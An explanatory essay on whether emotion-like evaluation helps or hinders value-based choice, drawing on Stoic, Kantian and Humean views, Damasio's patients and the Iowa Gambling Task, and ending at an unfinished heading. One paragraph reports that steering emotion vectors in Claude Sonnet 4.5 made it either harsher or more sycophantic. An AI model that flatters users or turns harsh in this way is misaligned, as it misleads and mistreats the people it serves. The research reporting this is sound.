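# Does removing emotion-like evaluation from an agent improve or impair its choices about value?

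## What affect-like evaluation is and what counts as removing it

People make choices using two kinds of process. One is deliberation, which is slow, explicit reasoning about options and their consequences. The other is quicker, and can make a job offer seem wrong or a stranger seem safe before the person could give a reason. Most people would call this emotion or gut feeling. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether it helps people choose well, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still describes it as debated whether emotion makes people more or less rational.

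Researchers can study this question through cases where quick, emotion-like evaluation has failed but reasoning has survived. The neurologist Antonio Damasio made such cases famous with patients who reasoned well but chose badly after damage to the front of the brain. Other researchers have asked healthy volunteers to set feeling aside, or have increased and decreased emotion-related activity inside language models. The findings are mixed, partly because these procedures remove different things and partly because "worse choice" has several meanings.

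Affect-like evaluation is a fast signal that marks an option or situation as good or bad before explicit reasoning, or without any. It is called "affect-like" because the definition does not require feeling, so an unconscious process in a person or a component of a machine could fit it. Value-guided choice means choosing by what is worth having or doing, as when someone picks a flat or decides whether to keep a promise. Answering a factual question, such as whether 91 is prime, is a different task, and someone could lose the ability to do one while keeping the other.

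### Two old answers

The ancient Stoics, who held that virtue was the only good, thought people choose best without emotions because they took emotions to be mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explains their view, a person who fears a tiger falsely judges that a life in danger is important. The Stoics considered an adult's mind entirely rational, so they took anger to be mistaken reasoning, a tacit agreement that hitting back would be good. Merritt's *Kant and Stoic Affections* stresses that this account of emotion has little to do with a war between reason and some animal part of the soul.

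Immanuel Kant adopted much of this view. He called apathy, the Stoic freedom from such states, "an entirely correct and sublime moral principle", and applied it to both affects and passions. An affect, such as anger, comes on suddenly, before a person can reflect. A passion, such as hatred, is a habitual inclination that can coexist with calm reflection. Kant wrote that both "shut out the rule of reason". Cohen (2014) explains in *Affects and passions* that an affect stops a person comparing one feeling with others, while a passion stops reason comparing one inclination with the sum of them all. On this reading, Kant's complaint is largely about a loss of proportion, in which one evaluation grows so strong that the rest no longer count.

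Merritt notes that the Stoics exempted a class of good feelings from their ban on emotion, and that Kant exempted respect and the feeling for the beautiful. Their advice amounts to weakening a few strong feelings, which is much less than removing feeling altogether.

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the idea that reason and passion compete, writing that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason only compares ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers causes and effects. Arithmetic can tell a merchant the total of his accounts, but he wants the total only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Knowing causes can tell someone what leads to pleasure or pain, but if they are indifferent to both cause and effect, that knowledge won't move them to act. Hume concluded that reason alone never starts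 an action. He thought it can't stop one either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason alone produces none.

Hume even held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. In his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. The passion gives way when the person learns that the belief is false. For example, a man who wants a fruit for its flavour stops wanting it once he learns that it tastes bad.

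On Hume's view, an agent with no passions would have no ends for its reasoning to serve, however good that reasoning was. Kant would deny this, since he thought pure reason could ground morality by itself. The two are closer on whether to quieten strong emotions than their best-known statements suggest. Hume defines strength of mind as the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones.

The calm passions also make Hume's claim hard to test, because a defender can always point to one that survived. His examples were benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children. He thought these passions steer people while producing so little sensation that people mistake them for reason. If he was right, someone who looks and feels calm may still be choosing by affect-like evaluation, so the absence of visible emotion is poor evidence that such evaluation has been removed.

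Damasio's theory, a modern relative of Hume's, has a similar problem. It proposes that choice is guided by somatic markers, which are bodily states, or the brain's simulations of them, that tag options as good or bad from past experience. Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, distinguishes two claims in it. The general claim is that people need bodily states to decide at all. The specific claim is only that such states help people anticipate the long-term outcomes of their options. Colombetti thinks the evidence supports neither adequately, and does not see how any experiment could refute the general version as it stands. The specific version is more useful for research because it predicts which choices should go wrong without these states.

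### Four things that go by the name of emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear to show how many parts a single episode of fear has. The hiker appraises the bear as dangerous, their heart speeds up, they have an unpleasant feeling, their facial expression changes, their attention narrows, and they have an urge to run. Theorists disagree about which part is essential, and their views fall roughly into three traditions, which emphasize the feeling, the evaluation or the motivation.

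A theory of choice has to distinguish the felt experience, the bodily response, the learned estimate of value (for example, that bears are dangerous) and the drive to act. These usually occur together, which is presumably why we call them all "emotion". William James even held that the feeling is the perception of the bodily changes. But there is decent evidence that the four can occur separately.

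Some affect-like evaluation comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, which is active when people value options. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, reviewed studies of patients with damage there. In a gambling task, the patients rated their winnings as pleasant, much as other people do, and their bodies also reacted to winning. But across studies, patients were fairly consistently bad at revising a learned value after the rewards had changed. This suggests that people can still feel reward after losing some of their ability to learn from it.

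People can also lose the bodily response without choosing worse. Heims and colleagues, in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004), tested people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of middle age and later that disables the nerves controlling automatic responses such as sweating and a racing heart. These patients did no worse than healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which the decks with larger immediate wins lose money in the long run. They scored lower only on a test of attributing emotions.

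The drive to act can persist after a reward has lost its value, as Rolls (2025) describes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. Someone who has eaten their fill of a food will normally stop working to get more of it, but after enough practice the action becomes a habit and continues anyway. Drive also seems to depend on partly different brain tissue. Messimeris and colleagues report that vmPFC damage moderately weakens the tendency to work harder for larger rewards, whereas damage to the ventral striatum and pallidum, deeper in the brain, abolishes it.

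The learned estimate of value is the closest of the four to affect-like evaluation. A bodily response may carry the estimate, a feeling may accompany it, and a drive may follow from it, but an experiment that removes one of those does not necessarily change the estimate.

Three more brain areas come up often. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eye sockets, and its middle portion overlaps with what most researchers call the vmPFC. Rolls holds that the orbitofrontal cortex computes how rewarding a thing is and quickly relearns this when circumstances change. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, helps link warning signs to automatic reactions such as freezing, though Rolls notes that damage to it hardly changes most emotional feelings in humans. The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, is part of the network that represents the state of the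 body.

### Ways of removing the signal

Brain damage is the most drastic method and has produced much of the evidence, but a typical study has about ten patients or fewer, and Messimeris and colleagues describe how much the patients differ. Tumours of the brain's lining tend to damage both sides, towards the front, while strokes more often damage one side, further back. A slow-growing tumour also gives the brain time to reorganise, and damage early in life tends to do more harm than damage in adulthood. Most patients in these studies have lost the vmPFC on one side only, so the other side may be compensating. A normal score can therefore mean that the area does not matter for the task, or that another part of the brain has taken over.

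A poor score is also ambiguous, because brain damage is seldom confined to one region. In one gambling task, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) felt less disappointment than other people and no regret. Later work suggested that the cause was damage further to the side, in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex.

An injury can also cut nerve fibres that run through or beneath the damaged area on their way to other regions. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) found that sucking out the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus macaques also interrupted fibres that deliver the chemical messenger acetylcholine to a neighbouring region, the anterior cingulate cortex. A standard test of orbitofrontal damage is reversal learning, in which an animal must give up a learned preference after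 the rewards have changed. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on disabling parts of animals' brains, the deficit on this test is much smaller when experimenters instead inject ibotenic acid, which spares the passing fibres.

*Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals*, a review, points out that human injuries generally also damage the fibres passing through the area. Some of the patients' deficits may therefore come from lost communication between other regions. This probably doesn't explain all of them, since the same review mentions many studies of rodents and New World monkeys in which fibre-sparing damage still caused deficits, though transient ones. Even a lesion confined to the vmPFC might remove more than valuation, because the area may have other functions. One theory is that it learns how different states of the world relate to each other.

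Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, show why loss of bodily feedback is not a neater test of the claim that choice depends on signals from the body. These signals reach the brain through the spinal cord, the vagus nerve, hormones and the facial muscles, and no known condition blocks them all. People whose spinal cord was severed at the neck played the Iowa card game normally, but signals from their facial muscles and hormones could still reach the brain. Damasio's theory also allows for an "as-if loop", in which the brain simulates a bodily reaction without waiting for the body.

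Pure autonomic failure affects the brain as well as the body. Scans of 15 patients showed reduced grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate, which makes their good performance on the card game harder for Damasio to explain. But the disease begins late, so the patients had decades to learn from intact bodily reactions. Dunn and colleagues conclude that it is virtually impossible to test the theory with every route for bodily feedback closed, which is a criticism partly of the patients as test cases and partly of the theory.

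Asking healthy people to reason instead of feel does them no damage, and the same person can make choices under both conditions. But an instruction is a weak way to remove emotion-like evaluation. It also changes what people attend to, how long they take and which considerations they can put into words, and any of these could alter a choice by itself. The experimenter also can't check that the evaluation has stopped. Hume's calm passions, for example, would continue unnoticed under any instruction to be reasonable.

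In language models, researchers can intervene directly. An emotion vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept such as "desperate" or "calm". Steering adds or subtracts some of this vector while the model runs, replacing the activity *h* at some point with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α sets the strength and can be negative. Removing the signal would require subtracting exactly the part of *h* that lies along *v*, leaving zero in that direction. Steering with a fixed negative α is not strictly removal, because it subtracts the same amount however much was there, and so can push the model past neutral into something like the opposite state.

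Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used emotion vectors to steer Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering away from happy, loving and calm made the model harsher, while steering towards them made it more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. The harshness might come from missing warmth or from an overshoot into hostility. The vectors probably also carry some accidental features of the stories used to find them, and they represent the emotions of the user and of fictional characters as well as those of the assistant. Turning one down could therefore change how the model interprets other people. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions" without claiming that the model feels anything, and the definition of affect-like evaluation doesn't require feeling either.

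### What makes a choice worse

Researchers judge choices by at least four standards. The easiest to apply is money earned, which many experiments use. This standard assumes that the chooser wants money, which is reasonable in a card game but much less so in ordinary life.

Consistency is a less demanding standard. Messimeris and colleagues count a choice as inconsistent when a person chooses differently when the same choice is repeated, or passes over the option they rated highest. Preferences should also be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A person who reliably picks the worst flat on a list can still be consistent, because these criteria don't measure whether preferences are good.

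A choice can also be judged by whether it fits the agent's own stated aims. Hume could accept part of this standard, since he allowed that people can choose the wrong means to their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in a burning house who sensibly wants to get out but panics, ignores the firefighter's directions and runs for the nearest door, which leads to the one part of the house without an exit. The weakness of the standard is that people state their aims badly, or state aims they do not have.

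Moral quality is the hardest standard to apply because it requires a view about what people owe each other, and researchers disagree about that. Without it, though, we could judge that someone chooses well because their choices are profitable, consistent and exactly as planned, even if they do terrible things.

Suppose a landlord has said for years that she wants the old couple downstairs to keep their flat for life. A developer offers her far more than the house is worth, provided the couple leave by Christmas. She feels nothing in particular about them, calculates the gain and accepts. She has done well financially, and she has been consistent if she would take the higher offer every time. But she has failed her own stated aim, and most people would say she has wronged her tenants. If she had always said she wanted to leave her nephew as much as possible, the same sale would fail only the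 moral standard. If she had accepted on Monday, refused on Tuesday and accepted again on Friday at the same price, she would be just as rich but inconsistent. An experiment that recorded only the sale price could not distinguish these three cases.

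## Patients who reason well but choose badly

Much of the modern debate began with one patient, a 35-year-old accountant who had surgery for a brain tumour. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985 as EVR, and Damasio called him Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He had been a good husband and father, and younger colleagues looked up to him. Then he developed headaches and began to neglect his work, which other people had to finish or correct.

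The tumour was a meningioma, a usually benign growth of the membranes around the brain. It had reached the size of a small orange and was pushing both frontal lobes upwards from just above the nose. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had destroyed. Later scans showed damage to the lower and inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, including the vmPFC. On the right, the damage also ran through the lobe's core white matter, which disabled much of the right frontal cortex. Elliot's damage therefore extended beyond the vmPFC, although the areas for language and movement were intact.

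After the operation he spoke, moved and remembered as well as ever, but he needed prompting to get up and go to work. If he had a client's documents to sort, he might spend the rest of the day reading one of them carefully and intelligently, or spend an afternoon debating whether to file them by date, size or relevance. Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths About Somatic Markers* quotes the 1985 report on his life outside the office. He took about two hours to get ready in the morning. To choose a restaurant, he would discuss each one's seating plan, menu and management, then drive to each to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

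His larger decisions went worse. He put all his savings into a building business with a man his friends had warned him about, and lost them. Loring and Meador (2006) write in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* that he resigned to start this business, but Damasio writes that his employer had already dismissed him. Several later employers fired him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him. He then married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and that marriage also ended. Next he considered marrying a woman 14 years older than him, whom he was trying to persuade to back a luxury travel business. Throughout, he described himself as cautious and averse to risk, so his choices were bad by his own standards as well as other people's.

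Yet he did well on almost every test. His IQ was in the superior range. He could hold letters in mind while counting backwards, which most patients with frontal damage do badly. He also passed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must notice when the examiner changes the rule without telling them. He could make sensible guesses about quantities such as the number of giraffes in New York City. Damasio had predicted that Elliot would fail some of these tests. Several professionals had already concluded that nothing was wrong with his brain.

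Damasio took some time to notice how little emotion Elliot showed. Elliot described the ruin of his life with such detachment that Damasio felt he was suffering more from the story than Elliot was. After a session of looking at pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot volunteered that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. Damasio writes that he later found the same combination of poor decisions and flat feeling in all twelve patients he studied with similar brain damage.

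Patients often reach a specialist like Damasio because their lives have gone wrong, so twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Meningioma Lesions* makes a fairer comparison, between meningioma patients with and without vmPFC damage. Both groups managed everyday life less well after surgery, so some of the decline probably comes from simply having a brain tumour. But the vmPFC group declined more and did worse on the Iowa Gambling Task, even though the groups did not differ in intellect, memory, language or perception.

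### Solving life's problems on paper

One explanation for Elliot's behaviour is that he had forgotten how people behave and what they expect of each other. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested this in a 1991 study that gave Elliot five tasks about social life.

In one task, Elliot had to suggest ways out of awkward situations, such as having broken a spouse's flowerpot. To get a friend to watch a different television programme, he suggested taking turns, using a set in another room and, as a last resort, getting rid of the television. Another task measured how readily he thought of consequences when someone is tempted to break a social rule, such as when a bank teller hands over too much money. He mentioned more than the comparison group did. He was also good at planning the steps towards a goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood, and at picking the cartoon that showed how a social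 scene would probably turn out.

The last task was a moral interview based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work. Participants say, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scorers rate the justification rather than the answer. The scale runs from obedience and fear of punishment at stage 1 to social contracts and individual rights at stage 5. Elliot scored between 4 and 5, which Damasio calls an excellent result.

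At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, Elliot smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio concluded that the fault came late in the process, at or near the point of choosing. He noted that most of the tasks had required Elliot only to list or predict things. They also didn't include the way other people in real life respond to what someone does and so create a new problem.

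The conclusion about choosing is less certain than the finding about knowledge. The moral interview asked Elliot to choose, and his answers were good. Saver and Damasio wrote that he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting, but Linquist and Bartol point out that the paper gives no measurement of his hesitation. The 1985 report had described him answering similar questions without hesitation. One was about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a shipwreck survivor because the man had killed his companion for food. Elliot said the psychiatrist was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not judge them. The study does establish, in one man, that someone can keep a good knowledge of social life and still live very badly.

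### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explains this gap with somatic markers. Suppose a woman once went into business with a charming friend who cheated her, and the loss made her feel sick. On Damasio's account, her vmPFC stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. The link is a disposition to bring the sickness back, not the sickness itself.

Years later, another charming acquaintance proposes a venture. When she thinks of how it might end, the vmPFC and the amygdala reactivate the old state through either of two loops. In the "body loop", they change her heart, gut and muscles, and her brain senses the changes. In the "as if" loop, they act directly on the somatosensory cortex, which registers the state of the body. The signal draws her attention to the bad outcome, and she may feel it as an unpleasant gut feeling or not notice it. She may reject the proposal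 at once or examine it more closely. She starts reasoning only after the signal has narrowed her options.

Damasio thinks unaided reasoning would be hopeless at this first step. He imagines a business owner who could win a valuable client, but the client is the worst enemy of the owner's best friend. To decide by calculation, the owner would have to estimate the money and the damage to the friendship over many years and put both on a common scale. Working memory would run out long before the owner finished. Markers can also be positive, which Damasio thinks is how people put up with surgery or graduate school for a later benefit.

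His best illustration is a patient with vmPFC damage who was trying to choose between two dates for an appointment. For almost half an hour, the man went through his other engagements, the possible weather and anything else that might matter. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and left. Boredom or embarrassment would have made most people stop deliberating within a minute.

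The theory is less definite than this summary suggests. Linquist and Bartol count 38 versions of it in the writings of Damasio and his colleagues. In 36 of them (2 × 3 × 6), markers act before the decision is made. These versions differ on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they improve speed, accuracy or both, and where they act: noticing that a decision is needed, generating options, finding relevant considerations, knowing when to stop, giving things a value, or ranking them. In the other two, markers are either necessary or merely helpful for carrying a decision out.

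The most direct early evidence came from skin conductance. Damasio and Daniel Tranel first confirmed that a sudden noise or a deep breath changed skin conductance normally in patients with frontal damage. They then showed the patients hundreds of slides, mostly bland, with an occasional disturbing one. Healthy people and patients with brain damage elsewhere reacted strongly to the disturbing slides, but the frontal patients' recordings stayed flat. Afterwards the frontal patients could describe the pictures and say which were horrible or sad, so they had been paying attention. One remarked that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but that they didn't.

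Linquist and Bartol note, however, that when the same patients described the pictures aloud, their skin responses were as strong as anyone else's. The damage had evidently left the connection between a picture's meaning and the body intact, but stopped it from working unprompted. They also object that nobody in this experiment had to choose anything, so the missing skin responses would not have been reactions to the consequences of an option.

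The early cases therefore support some steps of the theory much better than others. The slides support the claim that vmPFC damage weakens automatic bodily reactions to emotional material, and Elliot's history supports the claim that damage in this region can ruin everyday decisions. Neither shows that the vmPFC stores links between past outcomes and bodily states, or that losing those links caused the bad decisions. Nothing in these cases supports the "as if" loop, and the evidence that markers narrow the options before reasoning begins is mostly anecdotes like the one about the appointment.

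### Other explanations

The anecdotes also describe both indecision and rashness. Elliot could not choose a restaurant, yet he rushed into a disastrous business. Dunn and colleagues write that the theory predicts either extreme procrastination or choosing options that other people would dismiss at once. That prediction covers both behaviours but doesn't specify when to expect each.

A simpler suggestion is that Elliot had lost his drive. The 1985 report described him as "not spontaneously motivated for action". Linquist and Bartol suggest that he may have settled on a restaurant but lacked the motivation to go in, which sent him back to deliberating. This fits his mornings well but not the building business or the second marriage, which took considerable initiative.

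Linquist and Bartol also suggest that his brain had become bad at noticing when a decision was needed. He would act without thinking when it missed a real decision, and deliberate over trifles when it raised a false alarm. This would also explain why he did well in the laboratory, where the examiner announces each problem. But because the proposed fault could cause either too little deliberation or too much, it can explain almost any pattern of behaviour after the fact.

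Poor inhibition, as an explanation, has the opposite weakness to lost drive. Loring and Meador list impulsivity and irritability among the common effects of damage to the underside of the frontal lobes. Impulsivity would account for Elliot's investments and for his habit of dropping a task when something more interesting turned up. But impulsive people don't usually spend hours comparing seating plans, as Elliot did, and Loring and Meador report that his manners and temper stayed appropriate.

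Perhaps he could not give up a choice after it stopped being rewarding. This failure of reversal learning is common after vmPFC damage, and it would explain why one disaster did not prevent the next. His success at card sorting is weak evidence against this explanation, because the examiner says whether each card is right or wrong and the person has no attachment to the old rule. Giving up something that used to be rewarding may be much harder.

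Elliot may also have missed information that other people get from faces and voices. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested 20 patients with vmPFC damage, nine with damage higher up and to the side, and 23 healthy people. Only the vmPFC group was worse than the healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone with this problem might reason well about a business partner but miss the signs that he was dishonest. Elliot's normal score on the cartoon task is some evidence against this, though a drawing is easier to read than a person who is trying to deceive you.

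The most serious challenge to Damasio's theory is the explanation that these patients lose the ability to estimate value, and that the body has little to do with it. Damasio suspected that Elliot could no longer give different options different values, which left his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat". But a brain might compute those values without any bodily state, real or simulated. Elliot's lack of feeling would then be a result of the lost values, or a separate effect of the same damage, rather than the cause of his bad choices. People with pure autonomic failure score normally on the card game, which fits this explanation better than it fits Damasio's. If this explanation is right, Damasio was wrong about the mechanism, but his patients would still show what happens when people have to reason without a quick estimate of value.

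### Phineas Gage

Damasio presents Elliot as a modern counterpart of Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an 1848 explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. In the familiar story, a responsible man became profane and unreliable, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

The historical record on Gage is thin and contradictory. John Harlow, the doctor who treated him, published little about his behaviour for twenty years, though his first report mentioned that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles. In 1850 Henry Bigelow of Harvard examined Gage and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Loring and Meador report that 11 of the 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868 followed Bigelow, and none described a change in behaviour. Harlow and Bigelow may each have seen what they expected, since Bigelow doubted that different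 parts of the brain had different functions, while Harlow had studied under a professor who took that idea seriously.

The story people now tell about Gage comes from Harlow's fuller account of 1868. Malcolm Macmillan, a historian of psychology, argues that later writers embellished it and that Gage recovered well enough to work for years as a stagecoach driver in Chile. Hanna Damasio and her colleagues could only estimate the location of the damage, by measuring the skull and simulating the rod's path on a computer. Damasio concedes that we cannot be certain from the record whether Gage's emotions were impaired. His case is therefore poor evidence for any theory of how emotion affects choice.

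### Damage in childhood

Elliot lost part of his frontal lobes after 35 years of ordinary emotional life. Children who suffer such damage have far less emotional experience to draw on. Damasio describes a patient, first reported in 1948, whose frontal lobes were damaged around birth. The patient was courteous and knew a lot about makes of car, but he never held a job or formed a close relationship, and neither reward nor punishment seemed to affect what he did.

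*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities but lied, stole and failed to learn from punishment. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on the moral interview, where they reasoned at the level of young children, mainly about avoiding punishment.

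The contrast suggests that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral and social knowledge but can keep much of that knowledge if the damage comes later. That would fit Damasio's idea that rewards and punishments in childhood create most somatic markers, but also, equally well, a loss of the ability to learn from reward, whether or not the body is involved. Two patients are very few, especially since early damage can disturb the development of the rest of the brain.

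Another case shows how uncertain such histories can be. According to Damasio, a patient of Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield who was injured at 16 stopped developing socially and could not hold a job. Loring and Meador describe the same man, whom they call K.M., very differently. After the injury he had severe epilepsy and became violent. When he was 27, Penfield removed about a third of his frontal lobes to treat the seizures. K.M. then became pleasant and popular, joined the army, found work without difficulty and managed his money reasonably well. Hebb and Penfield concluded that diseased tissue can do more harm than missing tissue. If so, some of the impairment in other patients may come from a faulty signal rather than an absent one.

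### Moral judgement without motivation

Philosophers have used these patients to test motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated, at least a little, to do it. On this view, a person who said "I ought to pay her back" but had no motivation to do it would not really be making a moral judgement.

In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?*, Adina Roskies (2003) argued that patients with vmPFC damage are counterexamples to internalism, the view that being motivated is part of making a moral judgement. These patients use moral words correctly and reason about moral problems as well as other people, so she thought we should accept that they make real moral judgements. But they often fail to act on those judgements, and their flat skin responses suggest that the judgements don't motivate them. Internalists could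 reply that moral judgements motivate people who are rational or psychologically normal, but Roskies thought this made internalism too weak to be interesting.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008) that the patients' judgements were the wrong kind to test internalism, which concerns what a person thinks they themselves ought to do, here and now. In the tests, the patients were mostly asked about other people in invented situations, and nobody expects the thought that a fictional husband should steal a drug to move them to act. Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do supports this reply, since he seems not to have reached a judgement about what he himself ought to do.

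The skin responses are also weaker evidence than Roskies needs. A bodily reaction is not a motive, and the patients reacted normally when they described the pictures aloud. They may also have been more moved when stating a moral judgement than when watching slides in silence. A better test would record patients' skin responses while they decide whether to do something they believe they owe to another person.

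## The Iowa Gambling Task and what it shows

Elliot's decisions had ruined him, yet he passed almost every test his doctors gave him. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) described a card game that he failed. The game became known as the Iowa Gambling Task, after the university where the researchers worked. Much of the case for Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis now depends on it.

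### Four decks of cards

The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and has to make as much profit as possible by turning over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player sees only after turning them over. The player isn't told that the game ends after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Won in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net |
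|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

On average, each card from deck A or B loses $25, and each card from deck C or D gains $25. Someone who took all 100 cards from deck B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while someone who took them all from deck D would gain $2,500. Decks A and C have frequent, smaller penalties and decks B and D have rare, larger ones, but this doesn't affect the long-run totals.

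These sums are very hard to do during play, though they are easy on paper. Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with excellent memories and high IQs to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they couldn't work out each deck's net result. The researchers concluded that players have to rely on a rough sense of which decks are risky, much as people do when they choose a business partner.

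In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people played the game, along with Elliot and six patients like him. The healthy players tried all the decks, leaned towards A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. Elliot and the other six patients started in the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, although several had poor memories. Elliot played again a month later, then the next day, then six months after that, and never improved, whereas healthy people improved when they played again.

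The researchers picked the six patients because they were already known to make bad decisions. The experiment therefore shows that the game detects this problem in people who have it, but not that vmPFC damage usually causes it.

Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were too attracted to reward, too indifferent to punishment, or guided only by what was immediately in front of them. To choose between these explanations, they reversed the game so that the good decks had heavy immediate penalties and larger rewards later. The patients now avoided the good decks, which someone indifferent to punishment would not do. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future, whether it held gains or losses, and called this "myopia" for the future. According to Dunn and colleagues, the patients still did badly in a later experiment that made the bad decks even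 worse in the long run.

### A warning in the skin

The Iowa group next looked for signs of the somatic marker. In 1996 they measured skin conductance in 12 healthy players and seven patients with frontal damage that included the vmPFC. Both groups sweated slightly after winning or losing. As the game went on, the healthy players also began to sweat in the seconds before they chose a card, and they sweated more before choosing from A or B. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

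The following year the group published *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), in which ten healthy people and six patients played the game. The researchers stopped the players after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. By about card 50, the healthy players had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. By about card 80, seven of the ten could explain why. The other three never could, but they also chose well.

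Before they had any hunch, when they still said they had no idea what was happening, the healthy players already had anticipatory skin responses to the bad decks and were starting to avoid them. This led to the paper's most striking claim, that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does".

By contrast, three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This result matters more for whether reasoning can replace affect-like evaluation, because these patients had reasoned their way to the right answer and still chose badly. However, only three people showed this pattern.

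### Did the players really not know?

Open-ended questions are a poor way to find out what someone knows. A player may not mention a suspicion about deck B because it seems too tentative, or may want to get on with the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the experiment with more specific questions. Twenty students rated each deck, said which they would choose if they could draw from only one, and estimated each deck's usual win, how often it produced a loss and how large the losses were.

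From these estimates the researchers could calculate what a player ought to expect from each deck:

net per card = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

For deck B, a player with perfect knowledge would get 100 − (1 ÷ 10) × 1,250 = −25.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid the player best so far. Decks A and B are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them then is following the evidence.

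As early as card 20, most of the students knew that one of these decks was best. They named a good deck more reliably than they chose from one. Only two students ever chose well without being able to give figures that justified the choice. One of them seems to have been playing at random, and the other had given sensible reasons in words. A second group of 20 students answered the original, vaguer questions, and their answers reproduced the significant results from Iowa. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly, so the detailed questions probably hadn't taught the first group how to play.

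This is strong evidence against the claim that people choose well before they know why. That claim was already weak because the early shift in the 1997 players' choices was not statistically significant. But Maia and McClelland say they have not shown that conscious knowledge caused the good choices. A player might choose by a quick signal and work out the figures only when asked.

In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory had never required players to be unaware of which decks were bad. They said it requires an emotional signal, and that both the signal and the player's knowledge can be conscious. As evidence that knowledge doesn't produce the skin response, they pointed to the patients who lacked the response even though they knew which decks were bad, and who chose those decks anyway.

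One possible answer, from Maia and McClelland's paper, is that the damage cuts both the path from knowledge to action and the path from knowledge to the sweat glands. The experiment can't distinguish this from Damasio's explanation, because both predict a patient who knows which decks are bad, doesn't sweat and chooses badly.

Dunn and colleagues call the Iowa reply a retreat, and I think that is fair, since the group had earlier presented the early skin responses as evidence of a non-conscious signal. In the reply, the group gave up that result, which had made the card game so impressive. The reply is still consistent with the theory as Damasio first stated it, because he always allowed for conscious gut feelings.

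The timing of skin responses is also a problem for the theory. Xu and Huang (2020), in *Electrophysiological Measurement of Emotion and Somatic State Affecting Ambiguity Decision*, review an experiment in which 32 postgraduates knew enough to play well after about 40 cards. Before that point, their skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad. In another experiment, healthy players came to prefer the good decks well before their skin responses distinguished the decks. Responses that came after the preference can't have created it, though there were only eight healthy players in this second experiment.

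As a further test, Maia and McClelland suggested keeping players' working memory busy with another task. If an unconscious signal guides choice, the distraction should do little harm. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Hinson and others, in which people played a harder version of the game while holding a string of digits in mind. They chose worse and developed weaker anticipatory skin responses. This suggests that the bodily signal depends partly on the kind of thinking it was supposed to precede.

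### Giving up a deck that used to pay

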